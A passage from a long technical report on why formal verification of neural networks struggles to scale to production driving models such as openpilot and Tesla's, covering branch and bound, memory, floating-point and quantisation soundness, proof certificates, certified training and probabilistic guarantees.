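One split can also settle other neurons. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, x₁ lies between −1 and 2, x₂ lies between −2 and 1, and two ReLUs receive

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

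Both neurons are unstable, because z₁ can be anywhere from −2 to 22 and z₂ anywhere from −13 to 5. If z₁ is zero or negative, x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 5/7, so z₂ is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7 ≈ −2.7. In that case the second neuron is inactive, and the tool doesn't need to split it.

Plain linear bounds make poor use of the conditions that come from splitting a problem into subproblems, because they treat each neuron separately. Akinwande and colleagues explain that β-CROWN, part of the winning tool in VNN-COMP, solves this by including each split's condition in the bound calculation. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which uses the subproblems a tool has already proved to derive extra constraints for the remaining ones.

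These methods fail when the error in the bounds is spread over many neurons and no small group of splits removes enough of it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Even if splitting 10% of 800 neurons were enough, as it often was for ACAS Xu, there could be up to 2^80 cases, or 1.2 × 10^24. In practice, tools succeed mainly where they need few splits. The best configuration in the paper used an average of 122 subproblems for each CIFAR-100 property it proved, fewer than the 128 cases produced by splitting seven neurons in every combination.

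### Loose bounds

Verifiers need splits because the linear bounds have error. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −r and r. The tightest straight line above the ReLU runs from 0 at −r to r at r, so it passes through r/2 at zero, where the true output is 0. The largest error is therefore r/2, and it doubles when the range doubles. A larger perturbation radius widens the ranges and makes more neurons unstable. For one of the ACAS Xu inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

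The error compounds with depth. Suppose, for simplicity, that each layer doubles the error it receives and adds a new error g. After k layers the total is (2^k − 1)g, so ten layers give 1,023g. In a real network g also grows, because wider ranges produce larger gaps at the next ReLU, but some errors cancel, so actual growth varies from network to network.

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) saved memory by replacing linear bounds with cruder interval bounds in some inner layers of networks for handwritten digits. This had almost no effect on a network labelled 256×2, but the output bounds moved by up to 5.6 for 256×4 and by up to 792 for 256×6. Linear bounds also lose accuracy with depth, though more slowly than interval bounds. Extra depth also widened the bounds in the steering networks of Ghalan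 and colleagues, even when the number of neurons stayed the same.

Better lines can't remove all of this error. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that most fast verifiers of the time were versions of one method, which replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region around its graph. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is a triangle. The researchers then computed the best result that any method of this kind could achieve, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

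The next table gives their results for a normally trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The second column shows the share of test images for which an attack found an error. The other two columns show the share for which each method could not rule out an error.

| Radius | Error found by attack | Not ruled out by the best relaxation | Not ruled out by an exact solver in one hour |
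|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.1% | 26.4% | 13.5% |
| 0.03 | 20.4% | 65.7% | 48.7% |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 98.0% | 94.0% |

In a network with only 200 neurons, the best possible relaxation leaves 45% of the images undecided at a radius of 0.03. For normally trained digit networks, the largest radius that relaxation methods could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeded. The true limit lies between the two, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks. The gap was much smaller for networks trained with such a relaxation.

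The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU on its own and don't branch. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation of a single neuron, and its fast algorithm gave better results than the best possible method limited by the barrier. Branch and bound also overcomes it, because fixing a neuron as active or inactive removes the need for that neuron's triangle relaxation. The leading tools can therefore go beyond the barrier, but each further step takes more computation.

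### Memory

A linear bound on an activation has one coefficient for every input value that varies. The first layer of VGGNet-16 has 3,211,264 activations and the image has 150,528 values. If a tool stored every coefficient as a 32-bit number, it would need

3,211,264 × 150,528 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.93 terabytes

This memory requirement is about 80 times the 24 GB on the graphics processor that most VNN-COMP teams use. Doubling the image's width and height would multiply the requirement by 16, because the number of activations and the number of inputs would each quadruple.

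Nearly all of these coefficients are zero. Each activation in the first layer depends on a 3×3 window with three colours, so only 27 coefficients matter and the total falls to 347 MB. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes GPUPoly, a verifier that stores coefficients only for the earlier neurons that can affect each neuron. Standard methods ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons, while GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds.

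Storing coefficients only for the inputs that an activation depends on saves less memory in deeper layers, because each layer widens the window of pixels that can affect it. By the tenth convolution of VGGNet-16, an activation can depend on 92×92 pixels, or 25,392 input values, and the coefficients for the layer's 401,408 activations would take up 41 GB. A tool can use less memory by bounding a few neurons at a time, but this takes longer. If a property lets only one pixel vary, the tool needs just three coefficients per activation. These savings help explain how α,β-CROWN could prove the VGGNet-16 properties on a 24 GB card.

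The next table repeats the estimate for openpilot and for a camera image at the resolution reported for Tesla's older cars. Both estimates assume 3×3 windows throughout. The openpilot estimate assumes that the first layer of its 2022 network is applied to one road image at the newer size, and the camera image estimate assumes VGGNet-16's first layer.

| Image | First-layer activations | Input values | All coefficients | Non-zero coefficients only |
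|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, 224×224 | 3.2 million | 150,528 | 1.93 TB | 347 MB |
| openpilot, 256×128 | 262,144 | 98,304 | 103 GB | 28 MB |
| Camera, 1280×960 | 78.6 million | 3.7 million | 1,160 TB | 8.5 GB |

For the camera image, the tool would need the memory of about 48,000 of the competition's graphics processors if it stored everything, but only a third of one processor's memory if it skipped the zeros. A second convolution of the same kind, with a 5×5 window onto the image, would need 23.6 GB, which is nearly all of one processor's memory. Eight cameras would need eight times as much. A production network would probably shrink the image sooner than VGGNet-16 does, which would reduce these figures.

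Attention layers remove most of this saving. In full attention, every image position can affect every other, so after one layer each activation may depend on all the pixels. A common vision transformer cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers, which gives 150,528 activations. The coefficients linking them to the 150,528 input values take up 91 GB, since few are zero and can be skipped, and a verifier needs separate sets for the lower and upper bounds. The transformers in VNN-COMP avoid this problem only because their input has just 3,072 values.

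The weights also take up memory, though usually less. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that during branch and bound, most of the memory went to the slopes that α-CROWN optimises for each neuron. But at 32 bits each, Tesla's reported 10 billion parameters would need 40 GB, which is more than the competition's card holds, even before the tool computes any bounds.

### What more hardware buys

Adding graphics processors can reduce the memory each one needs, but the reduction depends on what the tool divides between them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two methods on a pair of 48 GB cards. Dividing both the weights and the bound coefficients cut peak memory use from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per card. However, this method required interval bounds in the inner layers, so it works well only for shallow networks.

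Dividing only the weights left the bounds identical to the last bit and cut the peak by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks. It also allowed a complete proof for a CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition. The paper's approximate formula for the peak memory per card is

h² × (d/P + 1 + C)

where h is the width of each layer, d is the number of layers, P is the number of cards and C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. On one card, the peak is h² × (d + C). With four layers and four matrices, two cards reduce it from 8h² to 7h², and even an unlimited number can't bring it below 5h². The measured savings were larger than the formula predicts, but the limit exists because every card still holds the full coefficient matrices.

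Hardware also speeds up branching, because a tool can bound many subproblems at once. The software library behind α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands in a single pass. On convolutional networks, *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for properties that let a few pixels change, got most of its speedup over an earlier tool from processing subproblems in batches. It was 11.5 times as fast when it ran in parallel on several graphics processors, but only 1.1 times as fast without parallel computation.

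Faster computers and longer time limits help little when the number of cases grows exponentially. If every unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only ten more neurons in the same time. Raising the time limit from eight minutes, as in the traffic-sign benchmark, to a full day gives the verifier 180 times as long, which is enough for seven or eight more neurons.

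A few large data-centre cards could hold the weights of openpilot's on-device model and process the coefficients in pieces, so memory is probably not the decisive obstacle. The harder problem is that bounds through so many layers, some with attention, may be too loose to prove a property with any feasible number of splits. For Tesla's newest network, even a single pass of linear bounds would be a major computation.

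### What better algorithms buy

Clip-and-Verify, a new algorithm that is now part of α,β-CROWN, makes it faster to update the bounds for the inner layers in each subproblem. Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN mostly computed these bounds once and reused them for every subproblem. In the network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing them could take 10 seconds per subproblem. Clip-and-Verify converts each split into a condition on the input and removes the part of the input range that violates it, as in the example with z₁ and z₂. It then updates the old bounds for the smaller range, which takes 0.3 seconds.

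The table shows the results Zhou and colleagues report for three benchmarks where the tool splits the input range. These results come from the more thorough of the method's two versions.

| Benchmark | Subproblems before and after | Time before and after | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (controllers) | 142 million, 5.3 million | 115 s, 84 s | 40, 40 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 1.5 million | 281 s, 169 s | 138, 139 |
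| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 2.1 million | 1,581 s, 2,846 s | 194, 194 |

On lsnc, the number of subproblems fell by 96%, but the time fell by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On NN4Sys, the extra work outweighed the saving. If every unstable neuron doubled the number of cases, even a 96% reduction would offset the growth from fewer than five additional unstable neurons.

Clipping helped more on some hard control problems. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN had found no proof after three days without clipping, but it finished in 22 hours with the thorough version of clipping.

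Clipping brought modest gains on image networks. Adding it to BICCOS raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. At most 168 properties could hold on CIFAR-100 and 157 on TinyImageNet, so clipping proved 10 of the 47 properties that BICCOS had left open on the first benchmark and 6 of 19 on the second. BICCOS had proved only two more properties than β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 and three more on TinyImageNet.

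Clipping cut the average time per proof on the competition's vision transformer from 22 to 11 seconds, but raised the share of properties proved only from 59% to 61%. Openpilot's on-device model has more than 400 times as many parameters as that transformer.

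## Would a proof about a benchmark file hold for the network in a car?

A proof about a benchmark file would not automatically hold for the same network in a car. Verifiers analyse an exported file and usually treat its numbers as exact. A car runs a compiled version of the network, often with less precise numbers, on images that other software has processed. Even a verifier that could handle Tesla's newest network would have to account for these differences.

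### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Computers round the result of most calculations, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000. In the order 1,000 − 1,000 + 4, the result is 4. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add the numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor.

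In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found for the first time that hardware differences affected their results. Kaulen and colleagues report that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so an input that violated a property on one machine did not always violate it on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that also accepted counterexamples whose outputs were within 0.000001 of a violation.

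| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, with tolerance | Proofs, no tolerance | Proofs, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |

For every tool, the number of proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of incorrect results rose, so the new errors were claimed proofs that a counterexample within the tolerance had overturned. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that only fifth and sixth place in the ranking changed.

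An overturned proof isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose a property requires y to be above zero, and the smallest possible value of y is 0.0000004. A proof of the property is correct, yet the input that produces this value counts as a violation under the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues give this contradiction as the reason for a new rule in 2026. To overturn a proof, a counterexample's input must now lie within the permitted set without any tolerance, and its output must break the property exactly when the organisers run the network with fixed software versions. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns the full ten points but can't overturn another tool's proof, so two tools can each earn ten points for opposite answers.

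The rule makes the results reproducible, but it doesn't always settle which tool is right, because the organisers' own run of the network also has rounding errors. These borderline cases matter little for a car if engineers require a margin, such as proving that y stays above 0.01 when the real limit is zero. Lower precision requires a larger margin. Near 1, a 16-bit number can be off by about 0.0005, which is roughly 8,000 times the rounding error of a 32-bit number and already more than the competition's tolerance.

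### Errors in the verifier

Some false proofs come from bugs rather than rounding. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used planted counterexamples to expose such bugs in leading verifiers. The 2026 competition version of the benchmark has 60 properties. Tools found counterexamples to 45, five tools proved the same 14, and the remaining property is undecided.

SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found none of the 45 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found them all. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on the undecided property, which no other tool answered, so it probably reported a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. Its 59 correct answers earned 590 points, enough for first place on the benchmark, but the penalty for the wrong answer reduced its score to 440. Vibecheck won with 53 correct answers and 530 points.

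NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, all on properties with known counterexamples. The published results don't show whether these were false proofs or faulty counterexamples.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. In 2026, SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on the benchmark's 100 instances and CORA gave one, all for satisfiable formulas. Rounding may have caused these errors, because a valid counterexample there has no margin. It must keep one output at or below zero, and any input value other than exactly zero or one pushes that output above zero.

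Benchmarks like these catch errors only where somebody knows the answer. They can't settle whether ACT's 77 additional proofs about vision transformers are correct.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. For a proof to be checkable too, the verifier has to record its reasoning in a certificate that a separate program can follow. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate as a tree that reproduces how the verifier split the problem into cases. Each branch ends in a list of numbers that the program can use to confirm that no counterexample exists in that case.

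The two-neuron network from the first section shows what these numbers do. With ε = 0.4, a counterexample would need y ≤ −0.1. Take the case where the second neuron is active. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never below x₁ − x₂, so y is at least 2 − 2x₂, and a counterexample would need

−2x₂ ≤ −2.1

The permitted range also gives x₂ ≤ 0.9. Multiplying this by 2 and adding it to the first inequality gives 0 ≤ −0.3, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers 1 and 2. However the verifier found them, the checker only has to confirm that they aren't negative, that the x₂ terms cancel and that the right-hand side is below zero.

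*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for such a check grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and numbers. The checker can use exact fractions, so the result doesn't depend on a solver's tolerances. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) points out that the solver then doesn't have to be trustworthy.

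The checker still has to be correct, but it is a much smaller program than the verifier. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible, but researchers have already built a certified checker for proofs from Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends writing checkers in functional programming languages, which make it possible to prove the checkers sound.

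The main drawback is the size of the certificate. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a complete proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network, because its size depends on the number of splits. The drone controller run, which had 2.63 billion subproblems, is an extreme case. About half of the subproblems in such a tree are end points, so with 1,000 eight-byte multipliers per end point, the certificate would take up more than 10 terabytes. For a proof with 122 subproblems, the average on CIFAR-100 in one study, even a million multipliers per end point would take up only about 0.5 GB.

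VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, which both the 2025 and 2026 reports describe as a longer-term goal. Certificates would settle disputes like the one over ACT, but they would still apply only to the exported file in exact arithmetic, so the network in the car can fail even when the certificate is valid.

### The file and the running program

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the running program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for a simple sum of fixed numbers.

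To test this in practice, the researchers manipulated a small classifier of handwritten digits, with about 166,000 parameters judging by its layer sizes, so that its behaviour depended on how it was run. One version classified 98% of test images correctly with 32-bit numbers but 0.1% with 64-bit numbers. The behaviour of other versions depended on the software library, the type of processor or the number of images processed at once. The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all of them missed the change in precision and the hardest of the changes in the order of calculation.

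An attacker designed these networks, so the results don't show how often an ordinary network would violate a proved property. For an honestly trained network, a margin would probably cover the differences. The threat is more serious if a carmaker buys a network from a supplier it can't fully trust.

More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the rounding happens in the car. Szász and colleagues suggest that the verifier should use the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the running program. This works for interval bounds if the program always calculates in the same order. A carmaker can insist on a fixed order because it chooses the chip and the compiler, though this might slow the program. But the proof then depends on the compiled program as well as the weights, so a new compiler version that merges two layers or reorders a sum can invalidate the proof.

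### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. Binarized networks, such as Postovan and Erașcu's traffic-sign classifiers, are an extreme example, and eight bits is a more common choice.

Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27. An 8-bit format can store them in steps of 0.01, with an error of up to 0.005 per weight. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the total error could reach 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. In practice most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically closer to 0.05. This is why a quantised network can work well even when a simple worst-case calculation can't show that it does.

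A proof about the original network also holds for the quantised network if its margin is larger than the greatest change that quantisation can cause in the output. Bounding that change is itself a verification problem, because the bound has to hold for every permitted input. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this problem with zonotopes, geometric shapes that PyRAT and CORA also use to represent sets of values. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers the related problem of certifying a network that runs with rounded numbers.

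The alternative is to verify the quantised network directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) concludes that quantisation does not make verification easier. It compares this to linear optimisation, which can be solved efficiently over real numbers but becomes NP-complete when some variables must be whole numbers. Rounding also turns each ReLU from two straight pieces into a staircase with up to 256 steps. A verifier can enclose the staircase between two lines instead of checking each step separately, but this loosens its bounds.

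Integer arithmetic has the advantage that sums are exact in any order, as long as the total does not overflow. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total has room for more than 100,000 products, and the largest layer of VGGNet-16 adds only 25,088 products per neuron. The rescaling between layers still rounds, but Szász and colleagues note that this kind of arithmetic allows the rounding error to be bounded, which could make practically sound verification possible.

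### Cameras and software updates

Other software adjusts an image's exposure and colours, and crops and resizes it, before it reaches the network. As with openpilot's warping, a robustness proof covers only changes to the finished image. If automatic exposure brightens a picture by 2%, a pixel value of 200 rises by 4, which is four times the usual radius of 1/255. The proof then no longer applies, even though the scene has not changed.

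A verifier could include the image processing as extra layers in front of the network. Cropping and most kinds of resizing are linear and easy to add. Exposure control is harder because it depends on earlier frames. A property could then refer to changes in light or camera position instead of changes to individual pixels.

When a software update includes a retrained network, every weight may have changed, so old proofs no longer apply. Judging by its version numbers, Comma.ai produced eight versions of openpilot from 0.9.9 in June 2025 to 0.11.2, which it announced in August 2026, or about one every two months. At least four of them changed the driving model. If a safety case contained 10,000 properties and each took eight minutes to prove, as in the traffic-sign benchmark, one machine would need 56 days to prove them again, almost the whole time between two versions. With 56 machines it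 would take a day. Someone also has to confirm that the update in the car contains the network that was verified, which outsiders can't do if the company keeps its networks secret.

### What would remain without a size limit

If verifiers could handle networks of any size within minutes, the main constraint on verifying frequent updates would be the cost of computing. Verifiers could also deal with quantisation by analysing the quantised network directly. This would still require an exact description of the chip's arithmetic, and the carmaker would have to keep the order of calculation fixed or use integers. Bugs in verifiers would remain a risk, and certificates for networks with billions of parameters might be enormous.

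The hardest problem left would probably be showing that a proof covers the images the camera and its software will produce in rain, in glare or with a dirty lens. A verifier can only prove a property for the set of images it is given, and making it faster doesn't provide evidence that the set includes those images.

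## Which changes could narrow the gap?

Researchers can change the network, the property, the guarantee or how they build verifiers. Probabilistic guarantees have covered the networks closest in size to production models, because they only require running the network many times. Training a network to be verifiable makes proofs much easier but lowers its accuracy. Proofs are even easier when only a few inputs vary, but they then cover very few of the images a camera could capture.

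### Training networks to be verifiable

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds during training, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust. The method that De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, builds on makes two estimates of the worst case for each training image. Both concern the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of a rival. One estimate is the margin after an attack has altered the image, which is too optimistic because a better attack might do more damage. The other is a lower limit from interval bound propagation, which is usually too pessimistic. The network trains on a weighted average of the two:

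(1 − α) × margin under attack + α × interval bound

If the attack leaves a margin of 1, the interval bound is −3 and α is 0.25, the weighted average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise it. With α = 0, the method becomes adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to attacks, though that resistance can seldom be proved.

De Palma's method also trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design, CNN-7, which has about 17 million parameters in its largest competition benchmark at standard width. The table compares the two networks. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image, and the last two columns cover only the first 500 test images.

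| Images and radius | Accuracy, teacher | Accuracy, certified training | Proved robust, teacher | Proved robust, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 2/255 | 88.2% | 81.6% | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% | 55.1% | 0% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% | 43.8% | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3% | 28.2% | 0% | 5.6% |

The largest test used ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and certified training was 12 percentage points less accurate than adversarial training. The drop from ordinary training is probably larger, since adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy. Even this test used images no bigger than the largest traffic-sign images in VNN-COMP.

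Better verifiers would recover little of the loss. On the full ImageNet test set, the verifier proved robustness for 14.1% of images on average, while a strong attack failed on 18.4%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that the proved share can't exceed the share that survives an attack, so a perfect verifier could add at most about 4.3 percentage points.

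A car that resists changes of one brightness step but misreads more ordinary scenes isn't obviously safer. The loss of accuracy is shrinking, though. Imitating the teacher raised accuracy on ImageNet from 26.4% to 28.6% and slightly increased the share of images proved robust.

Larger networks of this kind are still harder to verify. In results that Ladner and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a wider CNN-7 was more accurate than the standard one (85.4% against 83.5%) but was proven robust on fewer images (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the standard one. The wider network may still be the more robust of the two, because counting the timed-out images, it could be robust on up to 74.6% of images, against 72.6% for the standard one. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit without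 an answer, using nearly five weeks of computing time in total.

Lipschitz networks avoid most of this work. Their layers guarantee that no score changes by more than the largest change in any input value. If the top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, the prediction is therefore robust at radius ε. One run is enough to check this, whatever the network's size. De Palma notes that such networks do better than ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. However, they need special layers, so a carmaker would have to redesign and retrain its model, and might lose accuracy.

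### Proving only a small part

A verifier can also check just the last stage of a large system, as Cheng and colleagues did with Audi's network. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the tools check only the network that classifies them, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. In 2026, two tools settled all 1,080 properties, 418 of them with proofs. The benchmark's proposers suggest using such networks to screen inputs for a larger system. But each proof covers only a box around the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it.

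For control systems, researchers verify safety certificates, which are small networks that mark a set of safe states. The properties in the cersyve benchmark require that no marked state breaks a safety rule and that a system starting in the marked set never leaves it. Proofs about perception networks rarely offer this kind of closed-loop guarantee. The benchmark's networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and tools proved six of the 12 instances and falsified the rest. In a car, the inputs might be its speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, so the proof would depend on the perception network measuring them correctly.

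*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* offers a way to connect such partial proofs. Its framework, CoVeNN, splits verifying a network into a sequence of smaller problems. For a network in two parts, a verifier would prove that the first part's outputs stay within some range for every permitted image, and then that the second part behaves acceptably for every input in that range. Together, these results prove the property for the whole network, without the monitor that Cheng and colleagues needed.

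CoVeNN is designed to save memory. The range between the parts may include values that no image produces, which can make the second proof fail. CoVeNN then has to refine the range and try again, so a large network may still take too long to verify.

### Letting only a few inputs vary

An ordinary robustness property lets every pixel change independently, so most of the images it covers are ones no camera would take. A property that varies only brightness, camera position or the position of a patch is closer to what happens on the road. It is also easier to verify, because with so few inputs, linear bounds need far less memory and the verifier can split the range of each input. Splitting each range into ten pieces gives ten cases for one input and 100,000 for five, but 10^12,288 for a 64×64 colour image.

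This approach has reached some of the largest networks in the competition. TLL Verify Bench contains networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and in 2026 several tools settled all 32 instances, 20 of them with proofs. These networks are artificial, and many of their weights are zero. The largest cGAN network is about the same size, and the best tools proved eight of the 21 cGAN properties and falsified 12. CCTSDB also uses this approach, varying two inputs to a small sign detector.

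LinearizeNN is closer to driving. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator network produces these images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, 59 of them with proofs. The whole network has 203,000 parameters.

Real images contain sensor noise, so hardly any exactly match an image that a generator can produce. An engineer could cover the noise by allowing a small change to every pixel, but then every pixel value varies again. Separate proofs for individual conditions, such as fog and a dirty lens, also do not cover those conditions together.

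Proofs about camera motion can cover very small ranges. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves by up to 0.00001 metres or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. The proposers converted each movement into a range for every pixel, so the verifier must handle 5,376 varying inputs instead of one. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. A car at 108 km/h travels 0.00001 metres in a third of a microsecond. Covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 proofs, or about four months on one machine if each used the full time limit. Durand and colleagues tried to cover up to a metre at once for traffic signs and proved nothing.

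### Accepting a probability

Conformal prediction uses a sample of test runs to set a limit for future runs. The tester draws random perturbations, runs the network on each and gives each result a score, such as how far the output moved. Hashemi and colleagues use 8,000 scores for most of their networks and take the second largest as the limit. This limit is too low only if at most one of the samples came from the worst 0.1% of perturbations, and the probability of that is

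0.999^8,000 + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7,999 ≈ 0.003

With 99.7% confidence, the limit holds for at least 99.9% of perturbations. The calculation is valid for any network, provided the samples are independent and future perturbations come from the same distribution.

A segmentation network needs one guarantee for its whole output. A CamVid image has 691,200 pixels. If each had a failure probability of 0.1%, adding the probabilities to bound the chance of any pixel failing would give 691, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Hashemi and colleagues enclose about 4,000 sampled outputs in a convex shape, then use conformal prediction to limit how far other outputs can lie outside it. This gives tighter limits than bounding each output number directly.

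The method's run time depends mainly on how fast the network runs and how many samples the method takes. A lung-image network with 14.8 million parameters took 5.6 minutes, while an eye-scan network with 5.5 million took 9.8 minutes. The largest network, HRNetV2, is bigger than openpilot's on-device model. At openpilot's 20 frames per second, 12,000 runs would take ten minutes, so this kind of guarantee is probably feasible for that model today. NNV already includes an earlier version of the method.

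Randomized smoothing works differently, because it replaces the network's answer with a vote. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and returns the most common class. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, the vote stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The certificate covers every image within the radius, but it has a small chance of being wrong because the system has to estimate p from independent samples.

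If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25 and a share p = 0.99 of the noisy copies vote for the winning class, randomized smoothing certifies a radius R of 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 image, is about 0.4 brightness steps per value. Smoothing has no fixed limit on network size, and Hashemi and colleagues cite versions for segmentation as well as classification. But the guarantee applies to the vote, so the car would have to run the network on many copies of each frame. With 1,000 copies at 20 frames per second, it would need 20,000 runs a second.

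Conformal prediction allows rare failures that a proof for all inputs would rule out, and these can add up. If each frame brought a new random perturbation, a failure rate of 0.1% would allow 72 bad frames an hour at 20 frames per second. Random samples also rarely come near the worst case. Suppose a neuron adds up 150,528 values, each of which goes up or down by ε. If the directions are random, the sum typically changes by about 388ε, but if they are all the same, it changes by 150,528ε. An attacker looks for changes that align in this way, and a shadow or a dirty lens can also change many pixels in the same direction.

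### Writing verifiers with AI

Wehbe and Bak wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. In their account for the competition report, they call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from a developer's plain-language instructions. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new".

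Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the regular track, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. It solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, an older tool from the same laboratory, although nnenum entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor. The next table compares the top two tools on benchmarks with large networks, transformers or road scenes.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
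|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 18 | 18 proofs | 16 proofs |
| CNN-7 networks | 60 | 27 proofs, 11 counterexamples | 22 proofs, 11 counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 proofs | 111 proofs |
| Cut-down YOLO detector | 72 | 66 proofs | 64 proofs |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 counterexamples | 22 counterexamples |

None of these results raised the size limit. Vibecheck solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on only one of the 24 regular benchmarks, TinyImageNet, where it solved one more. The two tools tied on 13 benchmarks.

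The result also doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same. Bak helps organise the competition, leads the work on nnenum and proposed the VGGNet-16 benchmark, so he knew which techniques to ask for and how to test them. But experts like him can now try more new algorithms, and one of them may scale better. Proof certificates would be especially useful for tools whose code nobody has read in full.

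### Is size the wrong target?

A car's safety doesn't depend on its perception network alone, so a proof about the whole network may be unnecessary. Suppose a camera network and a separate radar system each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million cases. If the radar fails in 1% of the cases where the camera does, for example because both struggle in heavy rain, both miss it once in a million cases. That miss rate is still 100 times lower than either system's alone, and achieving it doesn't require verifying a large network.

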